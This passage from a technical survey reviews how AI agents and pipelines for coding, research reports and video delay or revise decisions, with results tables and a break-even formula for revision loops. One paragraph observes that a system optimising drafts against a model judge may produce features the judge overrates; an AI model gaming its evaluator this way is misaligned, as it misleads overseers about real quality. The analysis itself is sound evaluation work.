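Questions with more similar activations at step four also had runs of more similar length. The correlation between activation similarity and variation in run length was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12 percent of the variance. The correlation was stronger in Qwen-2.5-72B (−0.65) and appeared again in Llama on another set of questions (−0.83).

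Much of the link arises because runs that read the same documents have similar activations and behave similarly. The overlap in what the agents had read predicted the variation better than the activations did (−0.63). Once Mehta and Datta accounted for this overlap, the activations added no detectable information. The link was also absent on the hard questions, where a warning would be most useful.

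Early settling did not indicate whether an answer was right. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions that the model nearly always answered correctly and 0.93 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. Ten runs that all read a misprinted 1978 could agree as closely as ten that all read the correct 1987 on the firm's website.

The measure also cannot show that a commitment was premature. Showing this would require finding a run in which the agent committed to an approach and then failed to use evidence that should have changed it, and the experiment did not look for such cases. When Mehta and Datta told the agent after three steps to commit to a strategy, its runs varied 28 percent less than with an irrelevant instruction of the same length, but were no more accurate. They suggest using the measure to decide which questions need more runs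 or more evidence, and checking correctness separately.

### Holding back a choice until the evidence is in

Instead of detecting an early commitment, a system can delay it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, do this with ECLoop, a program that sits between a coding agent and the code it is repairing. The agent can read files, search and run tests freely, but ECLoop controls when it may edit the code or submit its work:

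1. A language model reads the bug report and the structure of the code, and lists what the agent should examine before each kind of edit and before submission.
2. ECLoop links each item to particular functions or files and discards any item it cannot check.
3. It records what the agent reads and runs, and shows the agent which items remain.
4. When the agent proposes an edit or submission, ECLoop holds it if a relevant item is missing and tells the agent what to examine.

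ECLoop may require an agent to look at the functions that call a particular function before changing it. It can hold a proposed action on the same target up to three times. After that, it lets the action through and records what was missing, so that an unsuitable list of requirements cannot block the agent forever.

Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with hidden tests. They used two models, each with two programs for running coding agents.

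| Model and agent program | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Failures it fixed | Successes it lost | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, mini-swe-agent | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 | −12.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, Codex CLI | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 | −5.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, mini-swe-agent | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 | −6.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Codex CLI | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 | −1.4% |

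Even with the extra checks, the average cost of a task, including the call that writes the list, fell by 1.5 to 10.2 percent, presumably because the agent spent less time on unproductive edits. But ECLoop also turned some successes into failures. Xu and colleagues attribute these failures to the agent repeatedly proposing the same action until ECLoop allowed it without enough evidence.

Blocking actions seems to help more than only telling the agent what to examine. On 100 of the problems, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system and 58 when ECLoop showed the list but never blocked an action. It also solved 58 when a prose summary replaced the structured list. These differences are uncertain because they come from only 100 problems.

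Reviewing the finished repair was less successful. With Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own work up to three times, it solved slightly fewer problems than with no review. Xu and colleagues conclude that later review cannot make up for decisions based on too little evidence. But ECLoop also gave the agent a list of what to look for, and Self-Refine did not. A fairer test of timing would give a reviewer the same list after the repair and let it examine the code.

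ECLoop depends on the quality of that list. A vague bug report may produce a list that omits something important. Because the same model writes the list and repairs the code, it may overlook the same thing both times. The method also relies on the structure of software, where a program can find every function that calls another. A report writer would need a different way to decide which sources are relevant to a claim.

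Even a complete list ensures only that the agent has looked at the evidence, not that it has understood it. The research stage that wrote 1978 already had the firm's page in its context, so requiring it to open the page before writing the date would not have prevented the error.

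## Outlines and plans in long documents and films

A coding agent can postpone an edit until it has read the relevant code. A system that writes a long report or makes a film can't wait as long, because it must divide the work into parts before starting any of them. Suppose a pipeline outlines the history of the bicycle-parts firm from the model's general knowledge of such firms, with headings for the founding, the products, the expansion abroad and the firm today. It then searches for material under each heading. If a larger company bought the firm in 2004, the pipeline never searches for the sale. A page about the products may mention it, but the sale is outside the topic of the products section, and the last section describes the firm as independent.

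Finished parts also constrain one another. If the section on products presents a brake as the firm's main success, the section on expansion may use that brake to explain the foreign sales. If the system later learns that the gears sold better abroad, it has to change both sections and any others that mention the point. The number of pairs of sections that can conflict grows quickly with length, from 10 in a document with five sections to 190 in one with 20.

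### Three ways to write a research report

*WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes existing research systems as following one of the first two procedures below, and its own system as following the third.

| Procedure | Order of work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Search, then write | Gather all the material, then write the report | No plan guides the search or the writing |
| Fixed outline | Write an outline, search for each section, then write the sections | The outline contains only what the model knew at the start |
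| Changing outline | Search, outline, search for what is missing, revise the outline and repeat, then write | The outline becomes fixed when the writing begins |

STORM, a 2024 system that writes Wikipedia-style articles, used a variant of the second procedure. It asked questions about a topic from several perspectives, searched for answers, built an outline from them and then wrote the article section by section. The outline was therefore based on evidence, but only on what the first searches had found. *Beyond Outlining* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that STORM did not change its outline after generating it. In the bicycle example, STORM would have covered the sale of the firm if an early question had turned it up, and probably not otherwise.

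### WebWeaver's changing outline

WebWeaver divides the work between two agents, a planner and a writer, which share a store of evidence called the memory bank:

1. The planner chooses whether to search, to write or revise the outline, or to stop.
2. After each search, another model picks the relevant pages. It gives the planner a short summary of each page and copies quotations and data into the memory bank.
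3. When the planner revises the outline, it can expand, add or rearrange sections. It lists under each section the identifiers of the evidence that belongs there.
4. Once the planner stops, the writer takes one section at a time, retrieves only the evidence listed for it, and writes the text.
5. The software then removes that evidence from the writer's context before the next section.

Li and colleagues tested the system on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks that experts wrote in 22 fields. With Claude Sonnet 4, it averaged about 16 search steps, 112 saved pages and two rounds of outline revision per task, and wrote reports of about 26,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each report's quality against a reference report, with 50 meaning that the two were equally good.

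| System | Report quality | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WebWeaver with Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.6 | 93.4% |
| WebWeaver with Qwen3-235B | 50.6 | 78.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 49.7 | 78.3% |
| WebWeaver with Qwen3-30B | 46.8 | 25.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.5 | 75.0% |

These scores compare whole systems that run on different models, so they don't isolate the effect of the changing outline. Citation accuracy depends heavily on the model. With the small Qwen3-30B, only a quarter of the citations from the same procedure were accurate. Training the model further on several thousand recorded WebWeaver runs raised citation accuracy to 85.9 percent.

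The better evidence comes from an ablation, a test that removes or varies one part of a system. Li and colleagues selected tasks on which the planner had gone through three rounds of outlining, and had the same kind of writer produce a report from each outline. Between the first round and the third, the reports' scores rose from 48.9 to 50.8 for comprehensiveness and from 46.3 to 48.4 for insight. GPT-4.1 mini also judged the outlines themselves, and their average score rose from 81.9 to 92.3.

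Reports written from the revised outline therefore scored about two points higher, but some of that gain probably came from the extra searching. The planner kept searching between rounds, and the writer can retrieve only evidence that the outline lists, so a report from the third outline also draws on more material. On a second set of tasks, the outlines improved most in how well evidence supported their sections, from 51.2 to 73.6, which fits this explanation. Separating the two effects would require collecting all the evidence first, then comparing a single outline written from it with the revised one. The size of the gain also depends on which tasks were selected. A planner that goes through three rounds has presumably found something to improve, so the gain would be smaller on tasks with an adequate first outline.

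Li and colleagues also compared their writer, which sees only the evidence for the section it is writing, with one that had the entire memory bank in its context. Restricting the evidence raised insight from 42.7 to 50.0, readability from 43.8 to 49.8 and citation accuracy from 86.7 to 93.4 percent. The gain in insight was over three times the gain from revising the outline, although the two tests used different selections of tasks. Much of WebWeaver's advantage thus comes from its memory, and a pipeline with a fixed outline could use the same kind of memory.

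WebWeaver's writer can't revise earlier steps. It can retrieve, write and stop, but it can't search or change the outline. If it finds while writing the last section that two sources disagree about who bought the firm, it can't send the question back to the planner. A better outline also doesn't correct a wrong date in the memory bank, and the writer will cite that date unless another search finds the right one.

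*ScaffoldAgent* (2026), a more recent system, can change its outline in response to some problems with the writing. It can expand a heading, cut back redundant branches or revise a section with weak support. To choose among these operations, it estimates how much a search has added, how coherent the outline is and how good a trial piece of text is. The trial text can reveal that a heading sounds sensible but gives the writer nothing to say.

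### Revising the whole draft

An outline shows which topics a report will cover but not what it will claim about them. Google's research agent, which Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion*, describe, therefore works on a complete draft:

1. It writes a research plan and a first draft, the latter mainly from what the model learned in training.
2. It reads the draft and the plan, and asks a question about something the draft lacks.
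3. It searches the web and writes an answer.
4. It rewrites the draft, using the answer to add details or check existing ones.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 20 times, and then writes the final report from all the answers and revisions.

The name is only an analogy to the diffusion models described earlier, since the system uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write each new version.

The system also improves the output of individual steps through what Han and colleagues call self-evolution. For example, it may write several answers to one search question, have a model score and criticise them, revise each one and merge the results. The ablation adds the two methods one at a time. The first two columns of results show how often a judge preferred the system's report to one by OpenAI Deep Research, and the other three show what percentage of questions with known answers the system got right. HLE is Humanity's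 Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and GAIA tests general assistants.

| Version | LongForm Research | DeepConsult | HLE, search questions | HLE, all text questions | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, search, write | 39.4 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 28.6 | 61.8 |
| With self-evolution | 60.9 | 59.8 | 30.6 | 29.4 | 63.0 |
| With draft revision as well | 69.1 | 74.5 | 33.9 | 34.3 | 69.1 |

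On reports, self-evolution added 21.5 and 35.3 points, more than twice as much as draft revision did. On the questions with known answers, it added 0.8 to 3.8 points, while draft revision added 3.3 to 6.1. This may be because self-evolution improves a report's breadth and presentation, which matter little for a short answer.

The scoring may be another reason. During self-evolution, a model judges drafts by criteria such as helpfulness and comprehensiveness. A model then compares the finished reports by the same two criteria, so the system optimises its drafts for something close to the final test. Han and colleagues chose and calibrated the final judge by comparing its preferences with human ratings on 200 reports. This makes the judge more credible on ordinary reports, but a system that optimises for a judge may produce features that the judge rates more highly than people do. The results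 on questions with known answers avoid most of this problem and are stronger evidence for draft revision.

More computation explains part of the improvement, since each added method makes the system slower, but it can't explain all of it. With only nine search and revision steps, the version that revised its draft already had a win rate 4.2 points higher than the version that used self-evolution alone and searched 20 times. Its search questions were also less repetitive, and the share of new points was more than 12 percentage points higher. Revising the draft thus improved the search as well as the text. For example, if the draft doesn't cover who owns the firm, the system can search for that next.

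Repeated rewriting has a cost that an average score can hide. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, gave five research agents feedback on their own reports and asked for a new version. The agents made more than 90 percent of the requested changes, but lost or weakened 16 to 28 percent of the content they had previously covered. The researchers measured this damage as a break rate:

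break rate = criteria that score lower after the revision ÷ criteria that the report met at least partly before

When the feedback asked for one missing point, LangChain's open research agent made 93 percent of the requested additions but had a break rate of 38.6 percent, and its reports covered less of the required material overall than before. When Perplexity's agent was told only to reflect on its report and revise it, the share of citations that supported their claims was 56 to 67 percentage points lower.

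Some of the measured losses may be noise, because the model that marked each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 might mark the same text differently a second time. But noise would not explain why coverage mostly fell. More detailed prompts and a separate revision agent did not solve the problem. These agents mostly ran on models from 2025. Unlike them, Google's system gives its last step all the earlier answers, from which it could restore a lost point. Still, a system that rewrites a whole report to fix one section risks damaging the others.

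### Planning one part at a time

A writer can postpone the details of a plan instead of revising them later. WriteHERE, a system built by Xiong and colleagues, starts with a single task, such as writing a detective story, and splits it into smaller tasks of three types: retrieval, reasoning and composition. It splits each of these further only when its turn comes, and stops when the tasks are simple enough to carry out. It can therefore write the third chapter before it plans the scenes of the fourth. If a character unexpectedly loses a key in the third chapter, the plan for the fourth can take this into account. However, the scheduling algorithm has no step that reopens a finished task, so the system cannot go back and change the third chapter to suit the fourth.

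Xiong and colleagues compared pairs of stories of about 2,000 words, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to pick the better one. They converted these choices into a score for each method. The ratio of two methods' scores estimates how often one beats the other, excluding ties.

| Method | With GPT-4o | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| WriteHERE | 2.14 | 2.85 |
| WriteHERE, with the whole plan made in one step | 1.10 | 0.92 |
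| WriteHERE, without task types | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Agents' Room, which plans first and then writes | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| One request for the whole story | 0.27 | 0.03 |

With GPT-4o, the full system won about twice as often as the version that planned everything at once, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about three times as often. But without the task types, the system did worse than Agents' Room, even though it still planned recursively. Postponing decisions helped only when the system also distinguished thinking about a scene from writing it.

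The advantage grew with length, as expected if early plans cause more problems in longer works. At 2,000 words, WriteHERE and Agents' Room were about equal on more than half of the stories, and WriteHERE pulled ahead at 4,000 and 8,000 words. Recursive planning also requires more model calls, and Xiong and colleagues did not give the other methods equal computation. The judge is only a moderately good substitute for readers. In earlier work, its scoring method had a rank correlation of 0.62 with human judgements, where 1 would mean the same order.

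OpenAI's o1-preview graded research reports for depth out of 5. WriteHERE with GPT-4o scored 4.79, and STORM, which uses a fixed outline, scored 4.30. A version of WriteHERE with the same search agent but no recursive planning scored 3.74. A fixed outline may therefore be much better than no plan, though a more flexible plan may be better still.

### Correcting a film before the expensive stage

A pipeline can rewrite a page of text with little computation, but a mistake in a film script may lead it to generate a whole video that it then has to discard. *Co-Director* (Song, Song et al., 2026) describes a Google system meant to catch such mistakes earlier. To make a short advertisement, the system writes a brief and a storyline, designs the characters and props, and plans each shot in a storyboard. For each shot, it then creates a keyframe, a still image from which a video model generates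 the clip.

The system checks two of these stages before it makes any video. A language model scores the storyline, and if the score is too low, the model rewrites the instructions and the system tries again. A second model looks at all the keyframes together, because a product that changes shape between two shots may look fine in each of them. It identifies the faulty images, and the system regenerates only those. Each loop allows at most three retries.

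In addition, the system makes four complete videos and keeps the best. After each one it adjusts its choice of creative direction, such as a dramatic story or a factual demonstration, towards the directions that have scored well. The ablation shows how much the early checks depend on this search:

| Stages checked and refined | Score with the search | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 69.4 | 67.2 |
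| Storyline only | 71.5 | not tested |
| Keyframes only | 74.0 | not tested |
| Both | 79.0 | 68.2 |

With the search, refining both stages added 9.6 points, and checking the keyframes was especially important for keeping the product recognisable. Without the search, the same refinement added one point. The early corrections evidently work best when the system can also choose among several finished videos, so it still has to generate them. Making several attempts also helps when the system learns nothing from one to the next. In the main test, the basic pipeline scored 68.5 with one attempt, four attempts in randomly chosen directions scored 75.7, and the full system scored 81.4, so more than half of the total gain required no such learning.

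Human viewers saw a smaller gap between Co-Director and Veo 3.1, the video model it uses, than the model judge did. The judge gave Co-Director 81.4 points and Veo alone 63.6, while people rated them 3.96 and 3.71 on a scale from 1 to 5, a gap equivalent to about 6 points out of 100. People also preferred Veo alone to AniMaker (3.07) and MovieAgent (3.22), two earlier pipelines that ran on the same underlying models, while the judge rated all three about equally. To these viewers, dividing the production into stages, as those two pipelines do, gave a worse result than asking Veo directly. However, the videos lasted only 12 seconds, and a pipeline should help more with a longer story.

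It may be possible to check an early stage before it is finished. *VibeVideoAgent* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) studies videos that a coding agent creates by writing animation programs. If a reviewer sees only the final render, a basic error in layout or timing can force the agent to rewrite the whole project. The system has the agent identify its riskiest decision and test it first in a minimal preview, such as a single image or three seconds of one shot.

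On 239 tasks, this raised audiovisual quality from 4.03 to 4.43 out of 5 for Claude Opus 5.5, from 4.03 to 4.27 for GPT-6 Astra and from 3.97 to 4.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, Sonnet's score for following the technical specification fell from 99.2 to 95.8 percent. Besides earlier checks, the agents gained tools for watching and listening to their drafts, so the improvement isn't due to timing alone. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which inspected the drafts, was also one of the two judges.

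### Tracing a visible fault to its source

A fault in the finished video may come from an earlier stage than the one where it appears. Suppose a character's red coat turns blue in one shot. If the instructions to the video model specified red, the error occurred when the clip was generated, and generating it again may help. If the instructions didn't mention the coat because the shot design left it out, a new clip could easily have the wrong colour again.

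*CineForge* (2026) describes a system that keeps the records needed to distinguish these cases. It saves the input and output of every stage and the links between them. When a reviewer finds a fault, the system follows the links back from the clip through the prompt, the shot design and the script to the overall plan. It assigns the fault to the earliest stage that the evidence supports, or marks the cause as unknown.

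The system can repair the current film within limits, but its main purpose is to improve later ones. If the same fault keeps appearing in different stories, the system proposes a small change to the rules of the stage that caused it, such as requiring every shot design to list the characters' clothes. It adopts the change only if tests on other stories show no harm.

After three rounds of such changes, the average score on 45 new stories rose from 4.02 to 4.38 out of 5. With the same pipeline and generation budget, a method that repairs the current video reached 4.12, and one that improves reusable skills reached 4.18. More checking doesn't explain the gain, because the number of review calls per film fell from 46.7 to 35.6 after the first round. The judge wasn't used to choose the changes, which avoids the overlap in Google's research agent, and it agreed with experts on 81 percent of pairs.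 The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tracing from that of the other parts of the method. *CineForge* also says that its mathematical guarantee for the rule changes does not prove that the system has found the true cause.

*Better Call CineCrew* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes CineCrew, a film pipeline whose reviewer works in roughly the opposite order. The reviewer first adjusts the continuity rules for a clip, then the instructions for the keyframe and the video, and changes the earlier staging of the shot only if necessary. This leaves more of the finished work unchanged, but the reviewer may retry a clip several times when its staging was wrong from the start.

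### Changing an early stage late

Human creators face the same difficulty when they use AI tools. *AnimAgents* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports how 12 professional animators and creative directors described preparing a film. They develop the ideas, script, designs and storyboard iteratively, and often reorder the storyboard. But they found it hard to remember earlier decisions and to keep the characters and style consistent as the material accumulated. One animator said that when they changed something from an early stage, the new outputs no longer matched the rest, and "I often have to redo everything from scratch".

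Regenerating the later material takes time and can also make scenes inconsistent. An image model may change details that nobody asked it to change, whereas a person who redraws one scene can copy the style of the others. Another animator had ChatGPT write all the image prompts in the same style, but the pictures from Midjourney still didn't match. In such a workflow, changing one character's design can make acceptable scenes unusable.

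The AnimAgents system keeps every version of an idea, script or design and shows which earlier version it came from. After approving the character designs, one user decided to make part of the story darker and added a new branch to the original concept. The coordinating agent passed the revised concept and the existing designs to the agent that wrote the script. The designs could stay because the change didn't affect them. In a study with 16 creators, participants rated the system higher for consistency and coordination than a single agent with fast image generation. The study did not measure how much work the system saved when a user made a late change, and the creators still decided themselves which of the later material to keep.

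## Checking and rewriting in loops

An error is cheapest to correct before other work depends on it, so many systems check and rewrite an output several times before they pass it on. Such a revision loop works as follows:

1. A model produces an output.
2. A checker accepts the output or reports what is wrong with it.
3. If the checker accepts it, or if the loop has used its allowance of rounds, the loop stops.
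4. Otherwise, a model rewrites the output with the help of the report, and the loop returns to step 2.

When a loop reaches its limit, the system has to choose which version to pass on. Many loops pass on the last one, which may be worse than an earlier version.

The checker can be the model that wrote the output, another model or an outside test, such as running a program. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different checkers separate right from wrong solutions to school maths problems. When Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, judged its own solutions, it accepted 83 percent of the right ones and 44 percent of the wrong ones, a difference of 39 points. The difference was about 80 points for a separate model trained to grade mathematical reasoning. An outside test can be more reliable, but only for what it measures. A program that compares every date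 with the bicycle firm's web page would catch the 1978 error each time, but it would also pass a history that left out the sale of the firm.

### When a round helps

Let p be the share of outputs that are right before a round begins. The checker raises a false alarm about a right output with probability f, and the rewrite then breaks it with probability b. A right output therefore stays right with probability 1 − f·b. The checker detects a wrong output with probability d, and the rewrite repairs it with probability r. After one round,

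new accuracy = p(1 − f·b) + (1 − p)·d·r

Suppose f is 0.2, b is 0.3, d is 0.6 and r is 0.7. If 60 percent of the outputs are correct at the start, the round repairs 16.8 percent of all outputs and breaks 3.6 percent, so accuracy rises to 73.2 percent. If 90 percent are correct, the same round repairs 4.2 percent and breaks 5.4 percent, so accuracy falls to 88.8 percent. The checker and the rewriter are equally good in both cases, but in the second they have fewer errors to repair and more correct outputs to break.

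Repairs and breakages balance when p·f·b equals (1 − p)·d·r, which gives a break-even accuracy of

p* = d·r / (d·r + f·b)

The break-even point in the example is 87.5 percent. If the four rates stay the same, further rounds move the accuracy toward this level from either side, but never past it. Starting at 60 percent, accuracy rises to 73.2, 80.1 and 83.6 percent, and starting at 90 percent, it falls to 88.8 and 88.2 percent. Repairing every detected error would raise the break-even point to 90.9 percent, while halving the false alarm rate instead would raise it to 93.3 percent. In practice, later rounds probably repair less than the formula predicts because, as with a series of gates, the remaining errors tend to be the hard ones.

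### Models that review their own answers

Two methods from 2023 made revision loops popular. One was Self-Refine, the cycle of self-criticism and rewriting that failed to help the coding agent described earlier. In the other, Reflexion, an agent writes down what went wrong in one attempt and keeps the notes for the next. The same year, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models relying only on their own judgement often failed to improve their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) recounts a further criticism, that some of the reported gains depended on access to the right answers. A loop that looks up the right answer before deciding whether to revise never changes a correct answer, so it can't lower accuracy, but a user who had the right answer wouldn't need the loop.

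Thinking models still have this problem. *RefineBench* (2025) tested 34 models on tasks scored with checklists. When the researchers asked for a better answer without saying what was wrong, five turns of revision changed the scores of commercial thinking models by −0.8 to +2.6 percent. The score of DeepSeek-R1, an open thinking model, fell by 0.1 percent.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models, some trained to reason, on three sets of questions. Always accepting a model's revised answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, for 10 of 28 on school maths and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang also compared five ways of wording the revision request on the reading questions. A neutral wording did the least damage, while those that pushed the model to change its answer changed more answers from right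 to wrong than from wrong to right.

One of the thinking models shows how a fairly careful reviewer can still lose ground. Phi-4-reasoning-plus solved 1,220 of 1,319 maths problems at first. Its review repaired 27 of the 99 wrong answers and broke only 31 of the 1,220 right ones, but the total still fell by four. At these rates, the break-even accuracy is 91.5 percent, and the model had started at 92.5 percent. (It also had only 1,024 tokens for its reasoning, which cut off about half of the first attempts, so it might do better with room to finish.)

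Reviews work best when an answer is easy to check. Stav and colleagues gave five models logic puzzles in which they had to mark each of several statements true or false so that a long formula held. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only means working through the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 74 percent of its wrong solutions and broke none of its right ones, raising its accuracy from 75.6 to 93.6 percent. On multiple-choice questions from a set of hard reasoning problems, the same model repaired 20 percent of its wrong answers and broke 38 percent of its right ones, and its accuracy fell from 35.0 to 34.5 percent.

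The strongest models in this study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, gained only 1.1 to 1.4 points on the reasoning and academic questions. Stav and colleagues suggest that such models may already correct themselves while they reason. They did not compare a review with a fresh attempt at the same problem, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

Measured accuracy can rise after a rewrite even if the model's reasoning is no better. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) points out that a scoring program may fail to find the answer in a model's first text, for instance because the model ran out of tokens, and then find it in the second. This could explain part of the largest gain on school maths in Zhang's results, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4 to 43.0 percent. The first figure is very low for such problems, and the scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong.

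The most recent test had more encouraging results. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, gave 13 models, all set to reason at length, the code and output of a simulator that predicts which of four designs for an LLM server will respond fastest. The researchers had planted a flaw in the simulator. With this flaw, it recommended the wrong design in half of the problems and the right one in the rest. After each model chose a design, the researchers asked it to review its choice without saying whether it was right. The table shows the results for five of the models, out of 174 answers each. The last column applies the break-even formula to each model's rates of repair and breakage.

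| Model | Right before review | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Right after review | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 | 1 | 166 | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 137 | 14 | 1 | 150 | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 102 | 23 | 9 | 116 | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 | 10 | 110 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 | 15 | 91 | 54% |

GPT-6 Astra was already right 88 percent of the time and still improved with the review, because it changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Terra started at 51 percent, just below its break-even point, and barely improved.

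These gains come partly from the request, which told the models to consider the simulator's limitations, and from the chance to open files they had skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol had read the flawed code in 4 percent of its first attempts but in 80 percent by the end of the review, so it may have improved mainly by reading more. GPT-6 Astra had read the code every time before its first answer, so its 14 repairs are better evidence of self-correction.

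About a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design, often because the model rejected a recommendation that the flaw had not affected. The models did better when Hwang and colleagues asked them more specifically to consider whether the flaw affected all four designs equally. They solved both problems in a matched pair in 37 of 60 attempts, compared with 31 after the ordinary request. In a second batch, the counts were 37 and 30.

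### Running code and other outside tests

Running a program gives a model information that rereading it cannot. The mathematics system of Basarkar and colleagues stores its reasoning as a program. If the program crashes, the model fixes only the faulty part. If it runs, the model uses the output to decide whether the reasoning itself needs to change.

On 1,483 competition problems, the system was more accurate than three other methods with four of the five models tested. With Llama 4 Maverick, it solved 80.7 percent of the hardest problems, 6.3 percentage points more than the next best method. With GPT-4o mini, however, a simpler method that wrote a program and tried again only if the program crashed did better. A crash shows that something is wrong, but a program can also run without crashing and solve the wrong problem. The model has to detect that kind of error itself, and a weaker model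 may be no better at detecting it than at solving the problem.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed this difficulty in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by choosing writing tasks that a program can check completely, such as writing a text that has an exact word count and includes certain phrases. After each draft, the program listed every remaining fault, and the model could revise up to eight times. Because the program detects every error and raises no false alarms, the formula becomes p + (1 − p)·r. A round can then never lower accuracy, and the result depends on how well the model repairs the faults.

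Average success rates across three kinds of task ranged from 17.4 percent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0 percent, but several other recent models succeeded only about three-quarters of the time. Model size predicted success poorly. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8 percent, while the much larger Qwen3 32B averaged 56.0 percent. The quality of the first draft did not explain the differences either. When Jiang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models identical drafts to correct to an exact length, Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 percentage points higher than the others'.

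The revision attempts were far from independent. Depending on the task, 79 to 90 percent of the failed runs contained a draft identical to an earlier one, and runs that had repeated a draft by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later. If each revision had an independent 30 percent chance of success, eight revisions would repair 94 percent of the faulty drafts (1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.94).

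To test whether the old drafts caused the repetition, the researchers deleted the earlier conversation from runs that were already repeating, leaving the current draft and its list of faults. On the word-count task, this raised the chance of something new in the next revision by 42 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points for GLM-4 9B, but final success rose by only 11 and 5 points. On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made the repetition worse. A designer can still use a repeated draft as an easily checked sign that another round of the same kind is unlikely to help.

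### Loops that never finish

A correct error message does not always reveal the cause. In *Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text*, Talukder, Mridul and Seneviratne (2026) had a model turn two life insurance contracts into ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the things in a field and how they are related. One program checked the file's syntax, and another looked for logical contradictions. If either found an error, a repair agent edited the file and the checks ran again, up to 1,000 times.

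In most successful runs, the file passed at once. In the other successful runs, the agent took between 1 and about 50 cycles to fix a minor syntax error. In the remaining runs, the agent never fixed the error, and the researchers eventually stopped the run by hand.

The syntax checker reported the line where it could no longer read the file, but the cause, such as a missing full stop, could be dozens of lines earlier. The agent kept rereading the lines around the reported one, although its instructions were to look further. When it couldn't find the cause, it guessed, adding commas, semicolons and repeated statements that made the file longer without fixing it. To save space, the software cleared the agent's detailed history after each failed cycle and asked it to summarise what it had tried, but these summaries rarely stopped it from making the same mistakes.

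Talukder and colleagues conclude that planning the ontology before writing it improved quality more than repairing it afterwards. An arrangement with separate agents for requirements, planning, coding and review scored 3.33 and 3.00 out of 5 on the two contracts, compared with 1.33 and 2.33 for direct writing. But this arrangement added both a plan and a reviewer, and the researchers did not test them separately. They also used a small model, with about 30 billion parameters, and ran each arrangement only once per contract. The study is therefore better evidence of how a repair loop can fail than of how often such loops fail.

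### Revising a program while it runs

A loop can also do harm by replacing work that would have succeeded. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ControlScope*, studied agents that write a short program to carry out a task, such as sorting files, and then run it. While the program runs, a reviewer can let it continue, change the details of its next action or rewrite the part that has not yet run. (Changing the remaining steps of a whole task raises further questions, which belong to replanning.)

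In one experiment, the reviewer could intervene only once, early in the run. It left the program unchanged in 391 of 432 cases, including 25 in which its response was malformed or the service failed. Reviewers that could only change the next action and reviewers that could also rewrite the program did equally well in all 216 comparisons. The reviewed runs did better than a run without a review in only two of these comparisons. In a separate test, reviewers that could see the running program's current values rewrote it nine times, compared with three times without that access, but the runs succeeded in 12 of 17 cases either way.

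Repeated reviews had more effect. Without any reviews, the programs completed 13 of 20 file tasks. With a thinking reviewer that could rewrite the program throughout the run, they completed 15 or 16, and with a reviewer that didn't think first, between 10 and 13. Ning and colleagues then took the runs in which the reviewer had rewritten the program and repeated them with only the first revision:

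| Reviewer | Successful runs with sustained revision | Successful runs with only the first revision |
|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| With thinking | 9 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

Only three runs ended differently, and in all three the later reviews completed a repair that the first had left unfinished. This is weak evidence for sustained revision, because if later reviews were as likely to hurt as to help, three changed runs would still all change in the same direction one time in four.

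Two failed runs of another file task show the opposite problem, in which the reviewer repeatedly replaced its own working programs before they could finish. It rewrote the program 71 times in one run and 62 times in the other. When the researchers let each version continue without further reviews, 49 of the 71 and 46 of the 62 met the goal. Both runs come from the same task and many of the versions are closely related, so these counts do not show how common the problem is.

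One remedy is to protect each new version from review for a while. On 20 new programs, Ning and colleagues blocked further reviews until a rewritten program had made five tool calls. With this protection, the models produced 19 percent less text, but the programs completed 13 tasks instead of 14. In the task that failed, continuous review had produced a way to read 300 files at once, which the protected version never gained.

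Sustained review can also add a lot of text for little improvement. On 87 simulated household tasks, a thinking reviewer with full freedom to rewrite raised successes from 85 to 87, while the models produced about 30 times as much text.

### Deciding when to stop

The break-even calculation also works for a single output. Suppose that a particular output is right with probability q, given everything the checker has found. Rewriting it repairs it with probability (1 − q)·r and breaks it with probability q·b, so another rewrite is worthwhile only if

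q < r / (r + b)

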